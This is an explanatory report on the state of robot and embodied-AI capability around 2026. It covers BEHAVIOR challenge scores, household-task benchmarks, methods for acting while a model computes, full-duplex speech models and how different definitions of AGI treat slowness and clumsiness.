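The organisers rank teams by Q-score, which counts a complete success as 1 and any other attempt as the fraction of the task's goals that the robot met. Suppose a robot has to pack five books. If it packs all five in two attempts out of ten and three in each of the other eight, its full-task success is 20%, but its Q-score is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.6) ÷ 10 = 0.68. The 2025 winner's Q-score was 0.26. A robot can have a high Q-score even if it rarely finishes the task. One entry from 2026, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic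 Embodied Intelligence* (2026), scored 0.70 at tidying a bathroom but finished the job in only two attempts out of ten.

Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, wrote that humanoid robots "still fail roughly 88% of household tasks", and credited the figure to Stanford's AI Index. The figure is the failure rate of the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner (100 − 12.4 = 87.6). That competition used only a simulated robot, which moved on wheels. Results also varied widely by task. Robot Learning Collective reports that its robot nearly mastered some tasks but failed all ten attempts at others, usually because of one very precise step or a sequence it couldn't quite follow.

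Task length matters too. On RLBench, an older simulated benchmark of mostly short tasks for a single robot arm, the best reported success rate is 89.4%. A robot with that success rate on each step would finish only 13% of tasks that required 18 steps in a row with no retries (0.894¹⁸). Real tasks allow some retries and their steps aren't equally hard, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain the gap between the two figures.

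### The 2026 results

In November 2026, the winner of the next edition completed 48.2% of its attempts. The table gives the four best hidden-test results from He and colleagues' report, with the 2025 winner for comparison. Two of those four results came from world action models, which predict what the cameras will show next as well as how to move.

| Entry | Approach | Full-task success | Q-score |
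|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (Robot Learning Collective) | Vision-language-action model | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026, first (The North Star) | Robot programs improved by a coding agent | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026, second (He and colleagues) | World action model | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026, third (Cyber) | World action model | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| 2026, fourth (Anyverse) | Agent-based system | 32.0% | 0.498 |

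The organisers had doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average length of the human recordings. Easier new tasks explain little of the rise, because results also improved on the original 50. In the team's own tests on public cases of those tasks, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner.

The North Star, a Huawei team, had come fourth in 2025 with 7.6%. NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a favourable account of the team's own report, describes the team's system. A coding agent reads the task and some example recordings, tries out actions in practice cases, and writes a program to control the robot. It then uses the logs and video to find what went wrong and revises the program. People can correct it at this stage. In the test, the finished programs run by themselves, though for some tasks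 the system uses a vision-language-action model instead.

Some teams had a frontier model control the robot during the test. Larchenko et al. used GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks, and it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the model they had trained themselves. They chose tasks on which Astra had already done better in trials, so its advantage on a typical task would be smaller. He et al. describe another team's system in which Astra completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparing for and carrying out a task took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens on average, while human operators need about six minutes per task.

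Such slow systems can compete because the simulator pauses while they compute. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allowed one second of computing for each simulation step, which covers a thirtieth of a second. A robot could therefore run 30 times slower than real time. For the longest task, that meant nearly 11 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of simulated time. A single decision could take up to ten minutes, during which nothing in the house moved. BEHAVIOR therefore tests planning and skilled movement but is a poor test of reacting in time.

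It also requires only limited transfer, because every team had 200 recordings of each task and the hidden test used new cases of the same tasks.

### Which physical robots work

For Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed how well physical robots could do 14 tasks without human control. They reached these judgements in February 2026:

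| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Works in the lab | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
| Serious limits, even in the lab | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish; watering plants; connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys |
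| Only parts of the task shown | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

None of the six household tasks had reached even a pilot, though some narrower versions had. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks. Rivière and Denain still classed laundry as a lab task because no robot was folding the full range of ordinary clothes commercially.

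Some researchers see transfer, the ability to apply a learned skill to new tasks and places, as the main bottleneck. A warehouse can keep its shelves and lighting the same, but people at home buy new pans and rearrange their furniture. Most demonstrations show a robot that has practised one task in one place. Navigation is further ahead than handling objects, partly because a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, while an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

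Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider this less of an obstacle because a household robot can work while its owner is out, and an industrial robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument is convincing for laundry. In a factory, it depends on the robot's speed. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of human work, but one working at a tenth does only two. In cooking, slowness can ruin the result, and the survey found the widest gap there between what robots had demonstrated and the full task.

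By February, a model from Physical Intelligence had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which was some evidence that robots could transfer skills to new settings. In September, the robot company Figure reported a larger test, described in Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. Its new model, Helix 2.5, had to collect toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that weren't in its training data. It fully completed 56% of the attempts, while a version trained from scratch completed 9%. These results come from the company itself and cover only three chores, but a test in 30 unfamiliar homes is better evidence about household robots than a video from one kitchen. It suggests that transfer had become possible but was still unreliable.

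### The Robot Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that he expected to be very hard for robots, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had earned gold in three events by going through a self-closing door, using a key, and cleaning a greasy pan with a sponge and water. In the other two events, they completed the silver tasks, which were turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog waste with a bag. They also made a peanut butter sandwich.

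The company started with a model already trained on many kinds of robot movement and trained it further on recordings of each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the task. An ordinary vision-language model with the same further training, but no earlier training on robot movement, never succeeded and got only 9% of the way.

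Some conditions were easier than Holson's. For example, the robot picked the key up from a table instead of being handed it by a person. Rivière and Denain note that the robot took about five times as long as a person and turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. They suspect that the company had trained it on those locks. The attempt is good evidence that a robot can learn a difficult new skill from a few hours of examples, but it doesn't show that the robot could open an unfamiliar lock.

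### Hands, touch, data and intelligence

Some failures are clearly due to the robot's body. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot couldn't have turned the shirt the right way out however good its model was. The robot also couldn't peel an orange without a tool. People do worse with grippers too. In ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, reporters found it awkward and tiring to fold laundry with grippers designed for recording training data.

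The BEHAVIOR recordings provide a fairer comparison, because people operated the same simulated robot that the AI systems control. They produced 200 good recordings of every task, so the robot's body can't explain why the best AI system fails about half the time. The data leaves out failed attempts, though, and according to Robot Learning Collective, even the operators often failed at some of the most precise steps. People would probably succeed less than 100% of the time under the competition's rules.

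Touch turned out to matter less than Holson expected. He had thought inserting keys and spreading peanut butter would require a robot to sense force, but Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Touch could still be important for reliability, since a robot that succeeds 52% of the time may be failing partly because it can't feel a key catch. Only a comparison of the same robot with and without force sensing would settle this.

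Prior training on movement made a large difference to both Physical Intelligence's and Figure's results, and companies are now collecting much more movement data. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects. Another Chinese company, Maniformer, told ChinaTalk that it had collected over a million hours. It pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they record with its grippers, and rejects much of what they send. A model can also improve at a task without more recordings of it. Larchenko and colleagues kept the same recordings for the original 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, but trained their model for longer and on more tasks, which raised its Q-score on those 50 from 0.260 to 0.371.

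Better decisions also help when the body stays the same. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) tested a coding agent on six tasks that most 2025 entries had failed. The agent explored each task beforehand, received detailed feedback from another model, and wrote code to control the robot. It averaged a Q-score of 46.5%, compared with 8.2% for the 2025 winner. The gap overstates the agent's general advantage because earlier entries had done badly on these tasks. Still, this result and Astra's on Larchenko's 14 tasks suggest that many of the 2025 failures came from poor decisions about what to do next or how to correct a mistake.

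But this kind of intelligence doesn't replace motor skill. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models write code to control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong reports the results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for finding a way through a warehouse, but none put a single item of laundry into the washing machine. They racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They moved boxes onto a shelf by pressing them between the robot's palms, never by grasping them with its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit.

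Anthropic similarly found that its language models handled objects far better when they supervised a trained vision-language-action model than when they controlled the robot directly. On most tasks, however, the trained model did better without a supervisor. The strongest language models helped overall on tasks that the trained model couldn't do alone.

Inconsistency accounts for many of the remaining failures. He et al. looked at every version of their system that they had tried and found that, for 79.5% of the test cases, at least one version had succeeded. Their final system completed only about half as many. Luck inflates the 79.5% because it counts the best of many tries, so a single robot shouldn't be expected to score that high. But it does show that the robot's body and the team's methods could handle most of the cases at least occasionally.

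### One robot for many jobs

At least in simulation, robots have become better at multitasking in AFP's sense, which means doing many different jobs on command. In 2025, Robot Learning Collective divided 50 tasks between four trained versions of its model. A year later, a single version covered all 100 tasks and did better on the original 50 than the four versions had.

That version still can't take on a new task by request, because it doesn't read instructions. The team replaced the written instruction with a learned list of numbers for each task, and the robot has lists for only 100 tasks. A language model that controls a robot can at least attempt an unfamiliar request, although the laundry results suggest that it may not complete much of the task.

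Training on many tasks can make a robot better at each of them. In 2025, Robot Learning Collective found that models trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, while the model trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up a dropped object using a movement it had learned in another task. Driscoll's networks reused components in a similar way.

Sharing can also make a robot confuse tasks. Seventeen of the BEHAVIOR tasks start in the same kitchen, so their first images look much alike even though the robot has to do different things. He and colleagues put such tasks into separate groups and gave each group its own small set of additional weights. Full-task success rose from 21.3% to 26.9%. The separation may not explain the whole increase, because this extra training used some new recordings and almost as much computing as the original training.

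BEHAVIOR, the Robot Olympics and the Artificial Analysis test each score one task at a time, so they don't measure how much worse a robot performs when it does two jobs at once. Some of the tasks do have overlapping parts. For example, the robot has to hold a self-closing door open while driving through it. The simulated humanoid had to keep its balance while using its hands, but a separate controller did the balancing, so the language model did not have to do both. A suitable test would have a robot wipe a counter while watching a pan, and also do each job alone for comparison.

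### Forecasts for home robots

Holson shortened his timeline for home robots after Physical Intelligence's results. Other people who build robots, including iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks and the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, expect home robots to take a long time.

Optimists can point to how quickly robots have passed tests that experts considered hard. Full-task success in BEHAVIOR almost quadrupled in a year. General AI models are also now competing with models built specifically for robots. ChinaTalk reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two robot arms. Many specialised models score far lower.

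ChinaTalk's reporters were nevertheless unimpressed by that month's Conference on Robot Learning. They acknowledged gains in benchmarks, hardware and data, but thought a non-expert would hardly notice them. A roboticist had told them the year before that even a perfect "robot brain" would be only about 20% of the way to practical impact, since someone would still have to build, sell and maintain durable hands and bodies.

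Part of the disagreement is about how reliable a home robot has to be. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could find a large market, even at around $20,000. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is well below that. Success rates also don't show how much damage a failure does. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although their instructions described it as fragile. A robot that handled 50 dishes a day and broke 1% of them would break one every two days on average.

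The fastest gains have also come under conditions that a home can't provide. The winning BEHAVIOR team's agent could practise in a simulator, where nothing real breaks and the scene can be reset. In a real kitchen, the robot has to work around people and pets, and its owner won't let it fail hundreds of times first. Figure's test is therefore a better guide than the BEHAVIOR scores to when home robots will be useful. The most informative next result would be a similar test with more chores, run by someone who doesn't sell the robot.

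## Acting while the model is still computing

The BEHAVIOR simulator pauses while a robot's software computes, but a real kitchen keeps changing. Engineers can shorten the delay with faster chips. They can also let the robot follow its old plan while a large model computes the next one, or give moment-to-moment control to a smaller, faster model.

### Five movements out of date

Suppose a robot makes 50 movements a second. Its vision-language-action model plans 50 movements at a time, called an action chunk, and takes a tenth of a second to compute each chunk. If the robot stands still while the model computes, as many robots do, its motion repeatedly stops and starts, unlike that of the human operators it learned from.

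If the robot keeps following the old chunk instead, it makes five more movements before the new chunk is ready. The new chunk begins at the moment the camera took its picture, so its first five movements are already out of date. The robot can skip them and start with the sixth, but that movement may not fit where the arm is now. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching from one to the other jerks the arm violently, and averaging them may send it into the obstacle.

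Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, propose a solution, real-time chunking. It resembles software that fills in a missing part of a photograph so that it matches the rest. Suppose the robot has made 25 movements of the old chunk when it starts computing the new one, so 25 remain. The method then treats the new chunk's 50 movements as follows:

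- **Movements 1 to 5:** The robot will make these before the new chunk is ready, so the method holds them at their old values.
- **Movements 6 to 25:** The old chunk covers these too, but the robot can still change them. The method pulls them towards the old plan with decreasing strength. On a scale from 0 to 1, their formula gives 0.88 for movement 6, 0.17 for movement 16 and almost zero for movement 25.
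- **Movements 26 to 50:** The old chunk has ended, so nothing pulls on these.

The method pulls the new chunk toward the old one during flow matching, which turns random numbers into movements in small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one where they overlap, and reduces the difference. This requires no retraining, but the extra calculations raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

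### Tests with added delay

Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot doing six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The total delay was about 110 to 140 milliseconds, and in some tests they added another 100 or 200 milliseconds. The robot made 480 attempts over 28 hours.

Real-time chunking lost no throughput (the share of a job completed divided by the time it took) even with 200 milliseconds of added delay, while a robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay grew. With added delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much that the robot's safety stop shut it down. Real-time chunking also had the highest throughput with no added delay, but that lead wasn't statistically significant.

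Even when the researchers subtracted the time spent pausing, the robot with real-time chunking finished parts of the jobs sooner, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. It also did clearly better at lighting the candle, the only job that allowed no second try.

All three researchers work at Physical Intelligence, which makes the model they used. A more important limitation is that blankets and cables mostly stay where the robot leaves them. The experiments show that a robot can work from old information when little has changed, but they don't show how it copes when something changes unexpectedly.

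An independent comparison, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026), was less favourable to real-time chunking. It tested the method and three alternatives in simulation with a different model. On a set of robot-arm tasks, real-time chunking did best when there was no delay, with about 75% success. With a delay of 20 movements (0.4 seconds at 50 movements a second), its success rate fell to about 20%. The simulated robot used long chunks, which may have put the method at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't contradict the physical tests. But it shows that smooth joins between chunks can't make up for information that is too old.

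### Moving smoothly and reacting quickly

A robot that never pauses can still react slowly, because it notices an event only when it next takes a picture for the model. In the example above, it takes one every 25 movements, or half a second. If a cup starts to tip just before a picture, the robot can respond a tenth of a second later. If the cup tips just after one, the response takes 0.6 seconds. The average is 0.35 seconds, compared with 0.40 for a robot that stops to compute. In general,

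average reaction time = *C* + *E*/2 when computing while moving, and

average reaction time = 1.5*C* + *E*/2 when pausing to compute,

where *C* is the computing time and *E* is the time the robot spends on each chunk before moving to the next. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derive these formulas and point out that computing while moving saves only half of *C*. Planning more often helps more. If the robot in the example started a new chunk every five movements, its average reaction time would fall to 0.15 seconds.

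Their own method, FASTER, doesn't wait for the whole chunk. Flow matching typically refines all 50 movements in ten steps, but the current picture largely determines the next few movements, so these need much less refining. FASTER finishes the next movement in one step and sends it to the robot while it works on the later ones. The researchers calculated these average reaction times, in milliseconds, from measured computing delays:

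| Model and graphics card | Pauses to compute | Computes while moving | FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 170 | 130 | 112 |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 (cheaper) | 622 | 470 | 372 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 237 | 180 | 78 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 799 | 600 | 229 |

The graphics card affects the delay of π0.5, the model Black and colleagues also used, at least as much as the method does, so published delays can be hard to reproduce. When *RAVEL* (2026) re-ran *DynamicVLA* (2026), a model for handling moving objects, one run took 371 milliseconds, compared with the 226 milliseconds the original paper reported on a different card. The slower runs probably contributed to lower success rates.

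Lu and colleagues also trained a robot arm to play table tennis, using about 14 minutes of demonstrations. The version that paused to compute failed to respond to the incoming balls. FASTER scored highest on both cards because it began its swing earlier and had time to turn the racket. Table tennis is a better test of reacting than bed-making because the ball keeps moving while the model computes.

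### A slow model and a fast one

Other robots divide the work between two networks. A large one decides what to do a few times a second, and a small one controls the movements. Figure described such a design for Helix in February 2025, and later tested a newer version of the model in 30 homes. In the original Helix, the large network has seven billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second. It turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into a list of numbers that summarises what the robot should be doing. The small network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with newer images and controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

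At eight updates a second, each list guides about 25 movements. If a bag of flour slips, the small network can tighten the grip without waiting for a new list. But these operating speeds don't measure how long the robot takes to respond to a surprise.

This could save a lot of time. In *RAVEL*'s timings, the part of the model that produces movements took 32 milliseconds by itself, less than a tenth of the time for the whole model. The drawbacks, according to Black and colleagues, are that the fast part has to stay small and the design needs its own training method.

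A related design in Agouzoul's comparison leaves the large model's chunk as it is but adds a small network that corrects each movement using the newest image. On the robot-arm tasks, this version succeeded about 70% of the time with no delay and 58% with a delay of 20 movements, while the uncorrected model fell from 61% to between 10 and 12%. The corrections keep an old plan useful for longer, but running the small network 50 times per chunk increased total computing by three quarters.

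### Which decisions a fast model can take alone

In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about decisions that a model can express as a choice between options, such as whether a message is a scam or which button to press. The name comes from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic judgement (System 1) and slow reasoning (System 2). Their fast models give a probability for each option after a single forward pass, without writing anything.

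One of them is Jev, which also attempted *Realtime-Bench*'s web tasks. These are its percentages of correct answers next to those of Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model in the test:

| Kind of decision | Jev | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| Finding and ranking information | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Dialogue | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 81.9 | 91.6 |
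| Computer code | 65.9 | 82.0 |
| Tables and logs | 78.7 | 95.2 |
| Forecasting | 44.1 | 61.6 |
| All 87 tasks | 72.6 | 81.1 |

Jev typically took 0.3 seconds per request, and Claude took 2.3 seconds. Claude is only slightly better for sorting and filtering, but much better when the answer has to be worked out.

The probabilities could help a system decide when to use the slow model. Suppose it acts on the fast model's answer when that answer has a probability of at least 90%, and passes the rest, a fifth of all decisions, to Claude. The average decision then takes about 0.8 seconds (0.3 + 0.2 × 2.3). However, the decisions it passes on take 2.6 seconds each, and these are likely to be the ones where something unexpected has happened.

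Making good individual decisions also doesn't guarantee success over a whole task. Jev and two other models each got 67.8% of recorded agent decisions right. But when their choices affected what happened next, they succeeded in 17.4%, 26.5% and 5.7% of attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate, since a wrong move changes every later situation. Because the models were equally accurate on single decisions, their different success rates suggest that they also differ in how well they recover from a mistake.

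Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model, had the highest success rate in these longer tasks, at 32.9%. It also chose without writing out any reasoning, and took only 60 milliseconds per request on a local chip in the test of single decisions, so its lead didn't come from slower reasoning. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on the longer tasks, so 32.9% doesn't establish a limit for frontier models.

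Only 14 of the benchmark's 138 interactive environments keep running while the model decides. In these, the previous action continues for as long as the model typically takes to respond. The paper gives individual scores only for Jev. Jev succeeded in seven of ten attempts to drive through a roundabout and three of ten at an intersection, but it failed every attempt to merge into traffic and lost every game of Pong by the maximum score. These results show that taking a third of a second per decision isn't enough by itself to succeed reliably, but without scores for slower models, they can't show how much Jev's speed helped.

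### Listening and talking at once

A conventional voice assistant waits for the user to finish, works out an answer and then speaks. Full-duplex speech models keep listening while they talk, which makes them one of the closest AI equivalents of concurrent multitasking.

They do this by dividing time into short slices. In each slice, the model takes in the newest piece of the user's speech, along with a record of what it has said, and produces the next piece of its own speech, which can be silence. Some designs alternate pieces from the two streams in one sequence, and others combine them at each step. If the slices last 80 milliseconds and the user says "wait", the model can start to fall silent one or two slices later.

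Shorter slices allow quicker reactions. *D2* (2026) reports a test of its own model on the first 200 interruptions in a standard benchmark. The model handled 99.5% of them at every slice length tested, but its typical delay was 0.40 seconds with 80-millisecond slices and 1.30 seconds with slices of about one second.

Stopping quickly when the user speaks isn't always right, because people also say "mm-hm" to show they are listening. Benchmarks test whether a model keeps talking when this happens. *DuplexAct* (2026) also tests whether the model can interrupt the user when it needs to. An interruption counts only if the model starts at least one second before the user would have finished.

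A model can react to an interruption at the right moment and still mishandle what the user said. According to *EchoChain* (2026), earlier tests focused on timing and did not directly check whether the rest of the reply took the new information into account. An interrupted model may also have prepared more speech than it has played, and *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) reports that existing tests didn't isolate whether the model tracks which part the user heard. Suppose a model has prepared "Take the pills twice a day, but never with alcohol", and the user interrupts after "day". If the model treats the whole sentence as spoken, it won't go back and give the warning.

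Using tools during a conversation is harder and much slower. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems with recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves while making requests that needed several steps. GPT-Realtime did best, completing 60% on the first attempt. The fastest system, Gemini Live 3.1, took 4.25 seconds, and a conventional chain of separate speech and language models took more than ten. All of them had persistent trouble with self-corrections, such as "book a table for Friday, no, Saturday", which require the model to change its plan as well as stop talking.

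*Context Spanning* (2026) applies the two-speed idea to speech. A speech model handles the conversation while an external language model works on the answer. The speech model fills the wait with a few words, as a person might say "let me check". It was competitive at using tools but weaker at dealing with interruptions, pauses, and conversations in which later requests depended on earlier ones.

None of these scores measures how much talking impairs a model's understanding of speech. That would require testing the same model's understanding both when it is silent and when it is talking.

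### Reflexes and prediction

Nervous systems are slow compared with computer chips, and they compensate partly by handling different problems at different speeds. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the thigh muscle responds after roughly 20 to 30 milliseconds, because the signal travels only to the spinal cord and back. If someone's arm is pushed off course, slower responses that involve the brain begin after about 50 to 100 milliseconds and depend on what the person is trying to do. Correcting a reach by sight, for example when the target suddenly moves, takes roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds.

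On the faster card, the calculated reaction times for π0.5 are similar to the time people take to correct a movement using vision. But the human figure covers the whole path from eye to muscle, while the robot's figure leaves out the time the arm needs to start moving. Robots also have something like a spinal reflex, a simple motor controller below the neural network that keeps each joint at its commanded position and usually runs many times faster than the network can.

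Reflexes can't solve the problem that all information about the body arrives late. Suppose a hand moves 2 centimetres every 20 milliseconds, and the latest visual information is 100 milliseconds old. The hand has made five such movements since then, so it is 10 centimetres further on than it appears. The brain can correct for this because it knows which commands it has sent:

estimated position now = last observed position + expected effect of the commands sent since.

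According to a leading theory, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, makes predictions of this kind. It receives copies of motor commands and predicts what the body will do and feel. When a prediction is wrong, error signals adjust the connections that produced it, so later predictions improve. People with damage to the cerebellum often overshoot when they reach for something, which fits the theory.

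For example, if a waiter lifts a bottle from a tray with one hand, the hand holding the tray hardly moves, because the brain reduces that hand's upward push at the right moment. If a customer takes the bottle without warning, the tray jumps up.

Some robot software makes the same correction. VLASH, one of the methods in Agouzoul's comparison, takes the robot's last measured position, adds the movements it has already committed to, and plans from where the body will be. With delays of up to 20 movements, it lost only about five percentage points on the robot-arm tasks. But for these tasks the test supplied the true future positions instead of predictions, so a real robot might do worse. *FutureRTC* (2026) also generates the images the robot can expect to see when it carries out the new chunk.

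Both these robots and the brain predict the effects of their own actions and use fast corrections below slower decisions. In people, though, the levels influence one another. A person who expects to be pushed can prepare either to resist or to give way, which changes their response a few dozen milliseconds after the push. The cerebellum also keeps learning during ordinary movement, for instance when someone puts on heavy boots, while the networks in these robots normally don't.

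### When the plan itself has to change

Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan to the sink and a child runs in front of it. The motor controllers can hold the pan level, and a fast network may steer the arm aside if its training included similar cases. Neither is likely to change the plan and return the pan to the stove.

Real-time chunking could even slow the change down a little, because it pulls the next movements towards a plan that no longer makes sense. The few movements it can't alter are less of a problem, since people also need time, typically about 200 milliseconds, to stop a movement they are about to make.

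The larger delay comes from making a new plan. If a frontier model takes four seconds per decision, as Astra did in *Realtime-Bench*, a robot moving at half a metre per second will travel two metres before the model decides. A two-speed robot can avoid this by stopping before it thinks, much as the chicks stopped pecking when they saw a predator. Stopping is a good response when the robot has a pan of water, but not when its pan is on fire.

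Stopping also requires some part of the system to detect that the plan is out of date. A fast network that only follows the latest goal, or a script like those Astra wrote for the moving keyboard, may keep pursuing an outdated goal, and the slow model can't change the plan until it receives the new information. Giving the slow model new observations while it reasons, as Schneider and colleagues did in Frogger and Snake, could help.

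The table tennis robot came closest to testing quick reactions, but its goal was always to return the ball. A harder test would change the goal at a random moment during a movement, for example by requiring the robot to catch the ball instead. It would measure separately how long the robot took to abandon the old plan and how long it took to begin a sensible new one. A fast network can shorten the first delay, but the second depends on how quickly the system can generate a new plan.

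## What the gaps imply for claims of near-human general intelligence

Claims about near-human AI usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers and forecasters define AGI differently, and a slow or clumsy system could qualify under only some of their definitions. An AI system's failure to load a dishwasher or keep up with a video game therefore counts against some claims and is irrelevant to others.

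### What each definition counts

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*,

where the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. *V*, between 0 and 1, is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

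*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using psychologists' work on it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It says an AGI must match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it uses a standard theory of human abilities to test this in ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and speed. Each area is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%.

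Forecasters often define AGI by the work it could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as human labour. FutureSearch, which compares several researchers' forecasts, defines it more loosely, as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

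The Metaculus forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes a physical task. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as an AI, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

The table shows whether each weakness would count against a system:

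| Definition | Slow reactions | Poor bodily skill | Weak concurrent multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Only if the environment keeps running while the agent computes | Yes, but with very little weight | Yes, but with very little weight |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for about a tenth of the score | No | Not tested directly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes, in jobs with live deadlines | No | Yes, in jobs that require it |
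| FutureSearch | Yes | No | Only if it affects most cognitive work |
| Metaculus's question | Hardly | Yes, in one assembly task | Hardly |

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, and the formula doesn't include computing time. If each turn is one move in a game, a model that thinks for ten seconds loses no reward. But a tester could make each turn a tenth of a second long. The same model would then have to fill about 100 turns with empty actions while it thinks, and its reward would fall.

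A simulated kitchen also counts as an environment, but describing it takes a long program. If that program is just 100 bits longer than the one for a simple puzzle, the kitchen counts 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less. A system could fail in every kitchen and hardly lower its total. Nobody can calculate the total exactly for a person or a machine, and Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially high because the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula is therefore a poor basis for saying that a system has reached human level.

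Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They do measure speed, with ten timed tests worth 1% each. A system earns the point for a test if it is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult, including the time it spends thinking. In one example, the system has to say "beep" whenever a speaker uses the letter Q. GPT-5 earned three of the ten points, for reading, writing and arithmetic.

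Two other items, holding a conversation without long delays and keeping a musical beat, also depend on timing and are worth 1% each. A system that failed these and the seven speed tests that GPT-5 failed could still score 91%. By this definition it wouldn't be an AGI, but it would look close to one. The "beep" example comes nearest to testing multitasking, since the system has to keep listening while it responds, but no test compares how well a system does two tasks at once with how well it does each alone.

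The word "every" makes the Forecasting Research Institute's definition strict. An emergency dispatcher listens to a caller, types notes and directs an ambulance, often at the same time. The job is mainly non-physical, so a system that couldn't do it would presumably not qualify, even if it beat professionals at everything else. The definition's cost limit could also rule systems out. Astra's run with memory on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 27 times as much per game as the human testers' basic pay, although playing unfamiliar games isn't an occupation.

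Metaculus's physical task is less demanding than ordinary housework because it has no time limit and requires only one successful demonstration. The system also has to be unified, for example by being able to report its progress while it assembles the car. A robot could do this without doing two things at once, by putting down the parts before speaking. A machine could therefore meet these criteria and still be far too slow and unreliable to clean a kitchen.

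### The case that general intelligence is already here

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They concluded that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

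Their university's account, by Erika Johnson, sets out the reasoning. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no person has either. We should therefore judge machines by the kinds of evidence we accept for people, which the four researchers arrange in three levels:

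- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
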